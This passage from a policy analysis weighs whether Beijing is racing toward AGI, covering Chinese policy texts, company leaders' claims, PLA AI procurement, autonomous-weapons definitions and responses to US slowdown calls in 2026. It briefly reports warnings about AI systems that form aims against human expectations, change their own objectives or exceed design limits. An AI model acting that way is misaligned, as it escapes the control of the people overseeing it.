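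The article helps the sceptic less than that suggests. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, translates a passage from it that equates general AI with "strong AI", a common label for human-level systems, and describes general AI as reasoning like a human. But the article's examples are modest, such as combining text, images and speech. MIIT, the industry ministry, also seems to have used the term in a modest sense. It included general AI in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, for projects that aimed to set up data centres with just 1,024 chips by 2025.

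Beijing's city government used the term *tongyong* AI in the title of a set of measures in May 2023, and specialists disagree about what it meant. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats the measures as the first systematic local policy to make AGI an achievable goal. Chan thinks the city used "AI" and "*tongyong* AI" almost interchangeably. The ordinary meaning, "general-purpose AI", fits the city's plans to apply *tongyong* AI to medicine, finance and self-driving cars. But the city also wanted to explore "new paths" toward it through robots and brain-inspired systems. General-purpose chatbots already existed, so this passage makes more sense if it is about AGI. The city appears to have used both meanings in one document.

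Central documents use the term rarely.

| Date | Source | Use of *tongyong rengong zhineng* |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI development plan | One passing mention, about mathematical models and theory |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | Stress on developing it |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | None in the published account |
| August 2025 | State Council's AI Plus policy | None |
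| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Half a sentence on exploring "development paths" for it |

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the five-year plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is true if we ignore the passing mention in 2017. The plan's drafters used a different term, "general-purpose large models", for the kind of system that companies already build. This suggests that by *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the term translated as AGI, they meant something further off. However, the plan's Chinese phrase for "development paths" can also refer to ways of developing something that already exists.

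Even if the drafters did mean AGI, they committed the government to very little. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that "exploring" paths implies neither a date nor confidence in any one method. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, takes the passage's brevity in a 140-page document as a sign that its drafters didn't understand how important AGI would be. But they may have understood the idea and doubted it, or thought an economic plan was the wrong place to discuss it.

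The English words have also become less reliable. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry had already said it "attaches importance" to Trump's new term. The ministry was probably being polite about an American choice of words, so its statement is not evidence that China is pursuing superintelligence.

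### The case that China is not racing

No outsider has found a Chinese crash programme that gathers money, chips and staff to reach AGI as soon as possible. The "AI megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects. The government is building a national computing network, but Chan describes this as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered data centres. He sees no sign that the state is taking over Alibaba's or Tencent's data centres.

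A race doesn't need a state programme. American companies are racing mainly with private money, and Chinese companies could do the same. So the lack of a crash programme is good evidence that the leadership has not organised a race, but it doesn't show that the leadership would object if companies ran one.

Official policy also concentrates on applications. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (September 2026) described Chinese officials as focused on widespread use that they can monitor and steer. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the five-year plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers built seven of the world's 28 smartest language models. Specialists disagree about what this emphasis means. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* says Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Arcesati's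 *China's next five-year bet on AI* says Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

The Jamestown Foundation objects that the party-state pursues applications and frontier research together, so evidence of the first is not evidence against the second. These documents are also instructions to provinces and ministries, and a provincial official can help factories adopt AI but can't build AGI. We would therefore expect the documents to be mostly about applications even if the leadership cared a great deal about AGI.

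Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who heads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission, has come closest to rejecting a race outright. ChinaTalk's sceptic quotes him as saying in early 2025 that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". This matters more than a scholar's remark because of Ding's position. The believer dismisses it as diplomatic rhetoric, meant to avoid alarming American policymakers. That may be right, because a government that was racing would have good reason to say the same. Ding also left room for restrained competition and promised no specific limit on research. His statement is therefore only weak evidence that the leadership has decided not to race.

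A better argument is that Chinese leaders don't seem to expect AGI soon. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Chan adds that Chinese policy documents give dates for adopting AI but never for a sudden leap in its abilities.

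He also finds little of the American fear that whoever builds AGI first will have a permanent advantage. At a conference on AGI in Beijing in early 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, argued that once someone has shown that a technical method works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. Someone who believes this has much less reason to race, because they would lose little by coming second.

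In reply, believers can cite Gao Wen, the laboratory director who has briefed Xi on AI. In February 2025 he wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong". He also called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. But he is one adviser, and he gave no date for AGI. The argument they are answering has a more serious weakness, which is that expectations can change within months, as many Americans' did after ChatGPT.

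Counting the publications that reach the sceptical conclusion overstates the independent evidence for it. Chan relies on ChinaTalk for the *People's Daily* article, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Chan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both ChinaTalk and Ó hÉigeartaigh. They may all be right, but they interpret much the same small set of public documents.

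### The case that it is racing, or soon will be

Company leaders have made the clearest statements. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said his company's goal was "AGI", using the English letters, which avoids the translation problem. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called AGI the only meaningful thing to work on in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in a September 2025 speech, saying that AGI was now a certainty and that AI would move on to superintelligence "capable of iterative self-improvement".

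These executives also have commercial reasons to promote AGI. Wu's company rents out computing power, and a belief in AGI gives customers and investors a reason to pay for more of it. An ambitious goal can also help a start-up recruit researchers. Their companies' work on new methods is better evidence of the ambition than their speeches are. Even so, Chan notes that Chinese executives rarely give dates as early as American executives do. A senior DeepSeek researcher, for example, warned in 2025 that AI could take over human work in the next ten to twenty years.

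Chinese leaders' meetings with the founders of AI companies show that they value these companies, but not that they share the goal of building AGI. Within weeks of DeepSeek's success in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. A year later Li invited the founder of MiniMax, which also aims at AGI, to a meeting. People who think Beijing is pursuing AGI see this as state recognition of the companies' goal. But at the meeting with Xi, hardware makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD had the most prestigious seats. Li's meeting with Liang was reportedly about the government's annual work report, which then promoted large models in general, along with AI phones and computers. Attention from leaders hasn't always meant lasting support, either. Li Keqiang, a previous premier, praised Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, years before the crackdown on his companies.

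The third argument is that outsiders look for the wrong kind of race. Many American companies expect to reach AGI by training ever larger language models with more compute. Some Chinese scientists think AI must first learn to act in the physical world, or that it should work more like a brain, and the state pays for research on these ideas. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries, works on agents with the core mental abilities of humans. Its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. In April 2025 Shanghai included robots, scientific AI and brain-inspired AI in its own programme. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a similar effort in Wuhan to reach general AI by exposing systems to real-world problems.

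This is the best evidence that parts of the state want AGI itself, because an institute for "general agents" with human abilities has a goal beyond commercial chatbots. It also means that a lack of giant clusters doesn't rule out serious work on AGI. But funding this research doesn't mean that Beijing is racing to build AGI. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that many past approaches to AI were meant to lead to AGI and didn't work. Governments often fund several long-term ideas because they don't know which will succeed. None of these programmes has a known deadline for reaching AGI or a budget close to what American companies spend on a frontier model.

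### Could there be a secret project?

A government that wanted to reach AGI first might hide the work. Chan replies that Chinese officials write about AGI quite openly, and that a government with something to hide would probably stop company leaders from talking about it so often. This is weak evidence against a secret state project, since companies could keep talking about AGI publicly while one was under way.

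His argument from Beijing's actions is better. If Beijing were secretly racing, he would expect it to import as many Nvidia H200 chips as it could, bring compute under central control, and stop companies from giving away their best models. It was doing none of these when he wrote in February 2026, and its later limits on H200 imports are consistent with his view.

The scale required also makes some secret projects implausible. A secret American-style project, based on very large training runs, would need a large share of China's best chips, and companies already short of compute would notice. A project on brain-inspired AI that used little compute would be much easier to hide, but nobody has yet shown that such methods can reach AGI. The absence of evidence therefore counts heavily against a large secret project but much less against a small one.

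### How company aims and state aims connect

The Jamestown Foundation cites Wu's statement that AGI is a certainty as one sign that the party-state now sees AGI as attainable and necessary. That inference is a mistake, because Wu speaks for Alibaba. Jamestown would need evidence that officials agreed with him or gave Alibaba resources to pursue AGI.

The Chinese state has real links to AI companies. It decides which chips they may import and which chatbots they may launch, and it can stop their founders from travelling. It also invests in some of them. Several state-led funds put money into Zhipu in March 2025, a few months after its chief executive had helped lead the launch of the Bank of China's AI programme. DeepSeek, by contrast, had no outside investors at the time and was funded by its parent company.

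These links give the state the power to stop or support a company's work on AGI, but the state can have them without wanting AGI itself. A company pursuing AGI may produce good models for factories and hospitals along the way, and officials can welcome those models while doubting the final goal. Companies can also present AGI research as a contribution to growth and self-reliance, which officials already support.

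The two sets of aims may be starting to conflict over open models, which anyone can download and run. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the leaders of Chinese AI companies reported no government pressure to keep their models closed. Yet other public reports suggested that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models. Restrictions would match one of Chan's signs of a race, because they would treat the companies' models as a strategic asset. But they could also come from the fear of technology leaks that seems to explain the travel limits, so they would not by themselves show that the state had adopted AGI as its goal.

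### Who built the race story?

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his explanation of the story's assumptions, which are that AI can speed up AI research and that, beyond some point, the leader can keep its lead indefinitely. He accepts that AI may reach such a point, but disputes the claim that China is racing to get there first and turn its lead into lasting dominance.

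Transformer gives examples of American companies using the story, drawing on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to argue for every policy the company wanted.

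This is good evidence that companies profited from the story, but not that the story is false. People can have selfish reasons for saying something true, and Transformer accepts that some of the people telling this story believed it. The idea of competition also isn't only American. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI would help China win the initiative in global technological competition, and in April 2025 he urged it to "win the advantage". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke don't deny this rivalry. Their argument is strongest against the narrower claim that China's leaders have set out to reach AGI first, for which there is little public evidence.

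However, the American story that China is racing can still become true. If American leaders believe it, they may speed up their own work and try to slow China's. Chinese officials then have to plan for a rival that openly says it wants to dominate AI, whatever they thought about AGI before. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may come to feel compelled to race, and Ó hÉigeartaigh himself calls the story a possible self-fulfilling prophecy.

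Some evidence suggests this has begun to affect Chinese debate. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that opened by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a Shanghai meeting said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, according to Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was there. This was one person at one meeting, and Chinese leaders already had other reasons to want strong AI. Still, because Chinese views may be changing, evidence from 2023 or 2025 can't settle what Beijing wants now.

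### What changed in 2026

Some of the sceptics' evidence is out of date. ChinaTalk's sceptic argued in April 2025 that Chinese investors didn't believe in AGI and that, leaving DeepSeek aside, no major Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion. In July 2026 Zhipu raised about $4 billion in a single share sale. The sceptic also said that China lacked belief more than it lacked chips, which is hard to reconcile with the prices Chinese buyers were paying for Nvidia servers by October 2026.

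Rendall and colleagues say that AI programs that write code are now crucial to AI engineering, so self-improving AI no longer looks like a distant possibility. Chinese companies discuss it openly. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the general idea "very plain". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AGI but not superintelligence far beyond it, though Wu has predicted both.

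The idea has moved closer to the top of the party. In *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, Ma (2026) interprets Xi's attendance at the World AI Conference in July as part of a push to make AI a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. In November *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published a warning about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI might form aims that conflict with what people expect of it and endanger humanity. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest statement about such dangers from an outlet of this rank. But some Chinese readers take the term to mean a looser "intelligence burst", and the warning may have been the journal's own view, with no change of policy behind it.

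Doubts about AI remain respectable in China. In October ChinaTechNews reported on an essay by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who argued that heavy spending on AI had brought few gains in efficiency outside the technology industry, especially in the United States. Jiang also thought today's models could handle only work that people can spell out step by step.

The developments of 2026 therefore weaken the claim that nobody important in Beijing takes AGI seriously, but they include no public evidence that the state is racing to build it. The evidence suggests that Beijing wants to keep AGI within reach, and that it funds several approaches and lets companies pursue it without having made it a national priority. The *Qiushi* article makes it harder to predict how long this will last, because a leader who believed its warning would have reason both to build such a system before the Americans did and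 to want nobody to build one.

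## What can be known about Chinese military AI?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. If Beijing had a secret AGI project, the PLA would be an obvious place to look for it. The PLA publishes a surprising amount about what it wants from AI, but much less about what it already has and how well that works.

### What "intelligentised" warfare means

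The PLA describes its modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gave it modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, and informatisation links them through networks. In the third stage, intelligentisation, AI analyses data from these networks so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. RAND (2026) calls this a top priority for Xi and part of the PLA's effort to match or surpass the American military by mid-century.

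*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study, explains that Chinese doctrine aims to paralyse an enemy by hitting the sensors, communications and command posts that let its forces work together. AI is supposed to find these weak points and help direct weapons at them. The study includes examples of what the PLA asked suppliers for in 2023 and 2024.

| Job for AI | Example of a PLA request |
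|---|---|
| Sensing | Recognising submarines from underwater sound |
| Targeting | Helping missiles tell a target from background clutter |
| Command support | Predicting how world events will develop, using news and other public data |
| Drones | Controlling more than 80 aircraft at once, over more than 200 miles |
| Influence operations | A system for making deepfakes, with source material in at least ten languages |

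Command software appeals to the PLA partly because the PLA doubts its own officers' judgment. In January 2026 the defence ministry put two top generals under investigation. According to Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, they were the military's last leaders with substantial operational experience. Lim argues that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both come from Xi's distrust of his commanders.

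The PLA's official newspaper nevertheless insists that humans make the final decision. Using keyword searches, Lim found 45 articles that said so in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Most of that increase comes from growth in the newspaper's AI coverage, from 967 articles to 2,513. Since the newspaper prints only what the military authorises, the count is good evidence of the official position, but it doesn't show how far officers would rely on software in battle.

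Doctrine also doesn't show what the PLA has fielded, because an army can write about a system for years before fielding it. A fielded system is one that ordinary units have, know how to use and can keep using while an enemy jams their communications.

### What the PLA tries to buy

Procurement notices are the best open evidence of how the PLA is acting on its doctrine. The PLA opened a procurement website in 2005, partly to reduce corruption (Lewis, 2005, *PLA Procurement Website*). Public notices also help it find commercial suppliers. CSET's 2021 study used about 350 AI contracts, and its two newer studies, both covering 2023 and 2024, are much larger.

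*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations. Of the 338 that won at least two contracts, almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. But state-owned companies and research institutes with military ties made up eleven of the top fifteen suppliers. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

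To learn what the PLA wants, Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 of its requests for proposals. They used a language model to select and translate documents, then checked a large subset by hand. Most budgets were small, and many requests had deadlines of three to six months. The researchers infer that the PLA is trying many things at once and expects some to fail.

These counts depend heavily on how AI is defined. CSET included virtual reality, data management and smart manufacturing. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) searched with two Chinese keywords and flagged only 1,617 tenders, from a database of more than 850,000 records going back to 2020. Translation adds more uncertainty. The Chinese term for "target detection" can also mean ordinary object detection, so a request that sounds like a plan to attack satellites may only be about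 spotting them.

Like the 2021 study, both CSET samples omit classified contracts and can't show whether a product worked. The requests also include no major weapons systems. Some requests may be evidence of weakness, since an army often asks for things it lacks. The requests have gone offline since CSET collected them, and CSET doesn't cite individual documents because they are sensitive. Other researchers have to ask CSET for its sources to check the findings.

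Newer evidence comes from a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, which ChinaTechNews summarised in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Procurement records showed the PLA seeking servers that could run DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of the model developer Zhipu, most recently in August 2026. The committees did not disclose what the visitors discussed. The committees' chairmen want tighter American restrictions on Chinese models, so they had a reason to choose alarming examples. But the article also mentions routine uses, such as writing medical records.

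Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used distillation, training their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). But a published experiment doesn't show that any military unit uses the resulting system.

### The Pentagon, parades and exports

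The US Defense Department published its latest annual report on China's military on December 23, 2025. Erickson (2025) notes that this edition focuses on new developments instead of repeating background. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the report says that in 2024 Beijing kept investing in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns. This matches the procurement notices, but it describes investment, not fielded systems, and the information is now two years old. The department may know much more than it can publish. It also has an interest in presenting China as a strong rival when it asks Congress for money.

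The Decoder reports that at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets. A parade shows which weapons the leadership wants people to see, but not how well their software works.

Exported weapons get a harder test, because foreign armies use them and sometimes complain. In 2019 an American inspector general reported that Iraq had more than ten Chinese CH-4 armed drones, but only one was fully ready for missions. People fly these drones by remote control, so the problem was maintenance rather than AI. That same year Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, said Chinese companies were selling drones "advertised" as fully autonomous, even for lethal strikes, but an advertisement is weak evidence that a drone can do this reliably.

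Foreign forces that meet the PLA at sea or in the air are another source. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, drew on military operators and officials from countries including the United States, Japan, India and Taiwan. Such people can describe how Chinese crews behave, but they would rarely know what software those crews use.

### Nuclear weapons and military AI declarations

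In Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the agreement in its own published account of the meeting. Because Xi accepted it himself, the agreement carries more weight inside China than anything in the PLA's newspaper.

The commitment is narrow, and the two leaders created no way to check it. Both sides can still use AI to detect incoming missiles or advise leaders in a crisis. The PLA has asked for software that interprets world events for strategic decisions, and a leader who trusted a mistaken warning from it would still count as the human in control. The military crisis communications that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 could help in such a case. The commitment was also easy for Xi to make, because a leader who distrusts his generals is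 unlikely to want a machine to launch missiles without him.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. China may have less of that motive now because its nuclear arsenal is growing.

China's record on broader statements about military AI is mixed.

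| Date | Statement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action from a summit in The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| 2023 | American political declaration on responsible military AI | Did not endorse | Launched it |
| September 2024 | "Blueprint for Action" from a summit in Seoul | Declined | Endorsed |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
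| February 2026 | Declaration from a summit in A Coruña, Spain | Declined | Declined |

None of these documents is legally binding. A government could sign all of them and still build the weapons it wanted, or refuse to sign one because it disliked the host or the wording. China's choices about which to sign are therefore weak evidence of its military plans.

### China's definition of a banned weapon

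Governments negotiate over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or limits particular arms. China supported a legally binding agreement as early as 2016, in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016). How much it would restrict depends on the definition. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes a ban on weapons with all of these traits:

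- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

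The ban covers only weapons with all five traits, so removing any one takes a weapon outside it. A drone that finds and kills soldiers without human approval would fall outside the ban if it had a working stop command. So would a drone that nobody could recall, provided it attacked only tanks. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five traits, since it would endanger their own troops. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little.

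China would let states keep "acceptable" weapons, which can be highly autonomous as long as humans can suspend them at any time. Each country would choose its own safeguards. The tank-hunting drone doesn't kill indiscriminately, but nobody can recall it, so it fits neither category. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that Canada also questioned the emphasis on lethality, which could leave room for non-lethal autonomous weapons.

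China argues that a general ban would weaken legitimate defence and that autonomy does no harm in systems such as reconnaissance drones. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a weapon that kills without human control should have to meet three other tests to be banned. The fifth trait shows that Chinese diplomats were already worried about machines exceeding human expectations before ChatGPT appeared.

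Russia and the United States, more than China, kept a CCW conference in Geneva from starting treaty negotiations in November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. This doesn't show that China would have accepted a strong treaty, because with Russia and the United States objecting, it didn't have to block one itself. A year earlier, China (2025) had called the CCW the most appropriate forum and urged states to keep working by consensus, which gives every member a veto.

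### Does military AI show a race for AGI?

The open evidence suggests that the PLA wants a lot of AI, but not that it is trying to build AGI. Most of its requests are for systems that do one job, such as recognising ships. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that the distilled models in the Reuters review are small enough to run locally without a frontier developer's computing power. In a *Foreign Affairs* article covered by Hvylya, CSET's researchers describe the PLA as "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and betting on incremental gains. The sums are also small by frontier standards. Over two years, the priced contracts in CSET's sample total less than 1 percent of ByteDance's estimated capital spending for 2026.

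People often confuse military AI with AGI because both involve the same companies and chips. DeepSeek wants to build AGI, but anyone can download its R1 model. A PLA server that runs a model like this is an example of diffusion, the spread of existing AI into use, rather than part of DeepSeek's effort to build AGI. The phrase "AI arms race" adds to the confusion because it can mean a competition to put AI into weapons or to build the most powerful AI. China could be racing to do the first without racing to do the second.

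Military demand could still push China toward the frontier. Chen, the state security minister, has warned that the newest American models mark a new stage in hacking. If the army agrees, it has a reason to want the best general models too. The visits to Zhipu may reflect that interest, or they may have been an ordinary customer looking at a product.

A military AGI project would probably be classified, so we can infer little from its absence from public notices. Clearer evidence of one would be a very large training cluster reserved for the PLA, or a leading developer giving its best models only to the military.

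## What did Beijing say and agree to when Americans called for a slowdown in 2026?

In the second half of 2026, prominent Americans called for slower AI development, and Chinese officials and advisers answered them. Their answers are more direct evidence of what Beijing wants than procurement notices and chip imports. Separately, Xi Jinping met President Trump three times that year and agreed to some limited steps on AI risks. The calls for a slowdown came from people who run or work for AI companies, and there is no public sign that the American government ever asked Beijing to slow down.

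### The American calls

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such an effort would eventually have to include China.

A September 12 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew official Chinese replies. He argued that the AI industry must slow itself down. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed his call for a coordinated slowdown.

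Someone who wants American companies to slow down may also want to hold China back, because a country with a long lead can slow down with less fear that a rival will overtake it. A Chinese official would see a bad bargain in which China loses access to chips at once, in return for American restraint that might never come.

### September: two ministries and three researchers

China's commerce ministry replied that the essay was more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". The *Global Times*, a party-owned tabloid, carried the ministry's remarks on September 14. Stan objects that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

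The ministry had a better case on chips than on the slowdown. In November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, one of the measures Amodei had asked for, but Washington did not adopt the slowdown. This doesn't show that his essay caused the rule, but a Chinese official who had expected chip controls without a slowdown would have felt vindicated.

The ministry handles export controls, so it had an obvious interest in the part of the essay about chips, which also helps to explain its answer. In the remark Stan quotes, it neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

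According to Faisal, the foreign ministry also responded within days and dismissed the proposals as fearmongering meant to preserve American technological supremacy. Faisal doesn't quote the ministry or name a spokesperson, so his paraphrase is weaker evidence than the commerce ministry's quoted words, especially on whether the foreign ministry denied the dangers or only accused Americans of exploiting them.

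The *Global Times* added comments from three researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology policy commentator, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He pointed out that Amodei accepted that pacing AI would eventually need China's cooperation, but wanted to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI in machines at a Shenzhen institute, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" instead of an ordinary business.

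Xiao is right about Anthropic's commercial interest, since Amodei's chip proposals would hurt its Chinese competitors. That is a reason to examine Amodei's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### December: "Development is paramount"

Amodei and Altman each published another essay on November 30, this time disclosing that their companies had already slowed some work. Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed "at a real competitive cost". Amodei also wanted American law to delay new AI capabilities by 60 to 90 days and let a US safety body block unsafe jumps.

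Two days later, Chinese experts discussed these ideas at a forum in Hong Kong. Faisal summarised the South China Morning Post's December 3 report on the discussion. Gao Wen, the laboratory director who has briefed Xi on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulators to make AI trustworthy without holding back technical progress.

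As his one exception, Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. Such behavior is close to what many Western safety researchers mean by loss of control. He and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about whether to slow other AI work before anyone has built such systems, and less about which systems would be dangerous.

His exception would be hard to apply. The panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. Xue Lan, who moderated the panel and heads the Tsinghua institute where Xiao works, warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. If so, a regulator who waited to identify such a system could act too late.

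Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, objected to letting a few company heads set the pace. He wanted evidence and market forces to decide it, and proposed regulating AI safety as governments regulate civil aviation. This comparison allows more restraint than his remark about markets suggests. Aviation authorities don't let an airline carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until it passes their tests, however long that takes. But they don't control how fast engineers design the next one, so the comparison supports checks before release better than limits on research.

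In Hong Kong, Gao rejected the very idea of slowing down. This was new, as the September speakers had mostly attacked Amodei's terms and motives. Faisal thinks the change was that China's own AI research establishment had joined the reply, but the *Global Times* had already quoted researchers in September.

The party-state did not present Gao's words as its own answer. Xinhua covered the forum the day it took place and named its hosts, three universities in Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore. It reported a speech by Harry Shum, council chair of the Hong Kong university, who said that the question about AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do, and that broad principles now needed clear laws, responsibilities and standards. Xinhua did not mention Gao or the argument about slowing down, but its report mostly covered the opening speeches, so the omission is not evidence that the leadership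 disagreed with him.

### What were they rejecting?

These replies contain at least three objections, though headlines reported them as a single refusal. Gao opposes slowing AI in general. Xiang objects to terms under which China would cooperate while losing access to chips. The ministries doubt that Americans want a slowdown for the reasons they give. One person can hold all three, but the difference matters because each objection would lead to a different answer if the offer changed.

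Chinese officials mainly questioned American motives, while experts who can't make commitments for the government made the clearest arguments against slowing down. This doesn't mean officials are open to a slowdown, because Beijing's own policies are meant to speed AI up and a ministry has little reason to discuss restraint that Washington hasn't offered.

Parts of the party-state take AI risks seriously, even though they distrust Amodei and think Americans use those risks to keep China behind. The state security minister's essay on AI risks appeared first. The next day, the internet regulator (the CAC) released its new AI safety framework, which warns about loss of control, and the *Global Times* carried the commerce ministry's reply.

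A different American offer could help distinguish the three objections. If the terms are the problem, Beijing should be more interested in a mutual slowdown that leaves chips out. If it distrusts American motives, it would probably refuse even that until Washington made a concession first. If it opposes slowing in general, changing the terms wouldn't help. Nobody with authority over American policy made such an offer in 2026.

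The closest thing to a test was a much smaller proposal on September 20, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Within a week, Beijing agreed to a communication channel. This is some evidence that Beijing will accept American safety proposals when they don't come with chip controls. But a channel for warnings wouldn't slow any Chinese company, so Beijing's agreement is weak evidence of how it would answer a real offer to slow down.

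The replies are also poor evidence of whether China is racing. A government that wanted to reach AGI first would refuse to slow, but so would one that only wanted to catch up. If both countries slowed equally, the American lead would remain, and tighter chip controls could widen it. Beijing would have good reason to reject Amodei's September plan even if it had no interest in AGI.

### Beijing in May: a dialogue that one side announced

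Xi and Trump first met in 2026 in Beijing in May, before any of these calls. A few days later, on May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in answer to a question at a daily briefing that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He also said that the two countries should promote AI's development as well as improve its governance.

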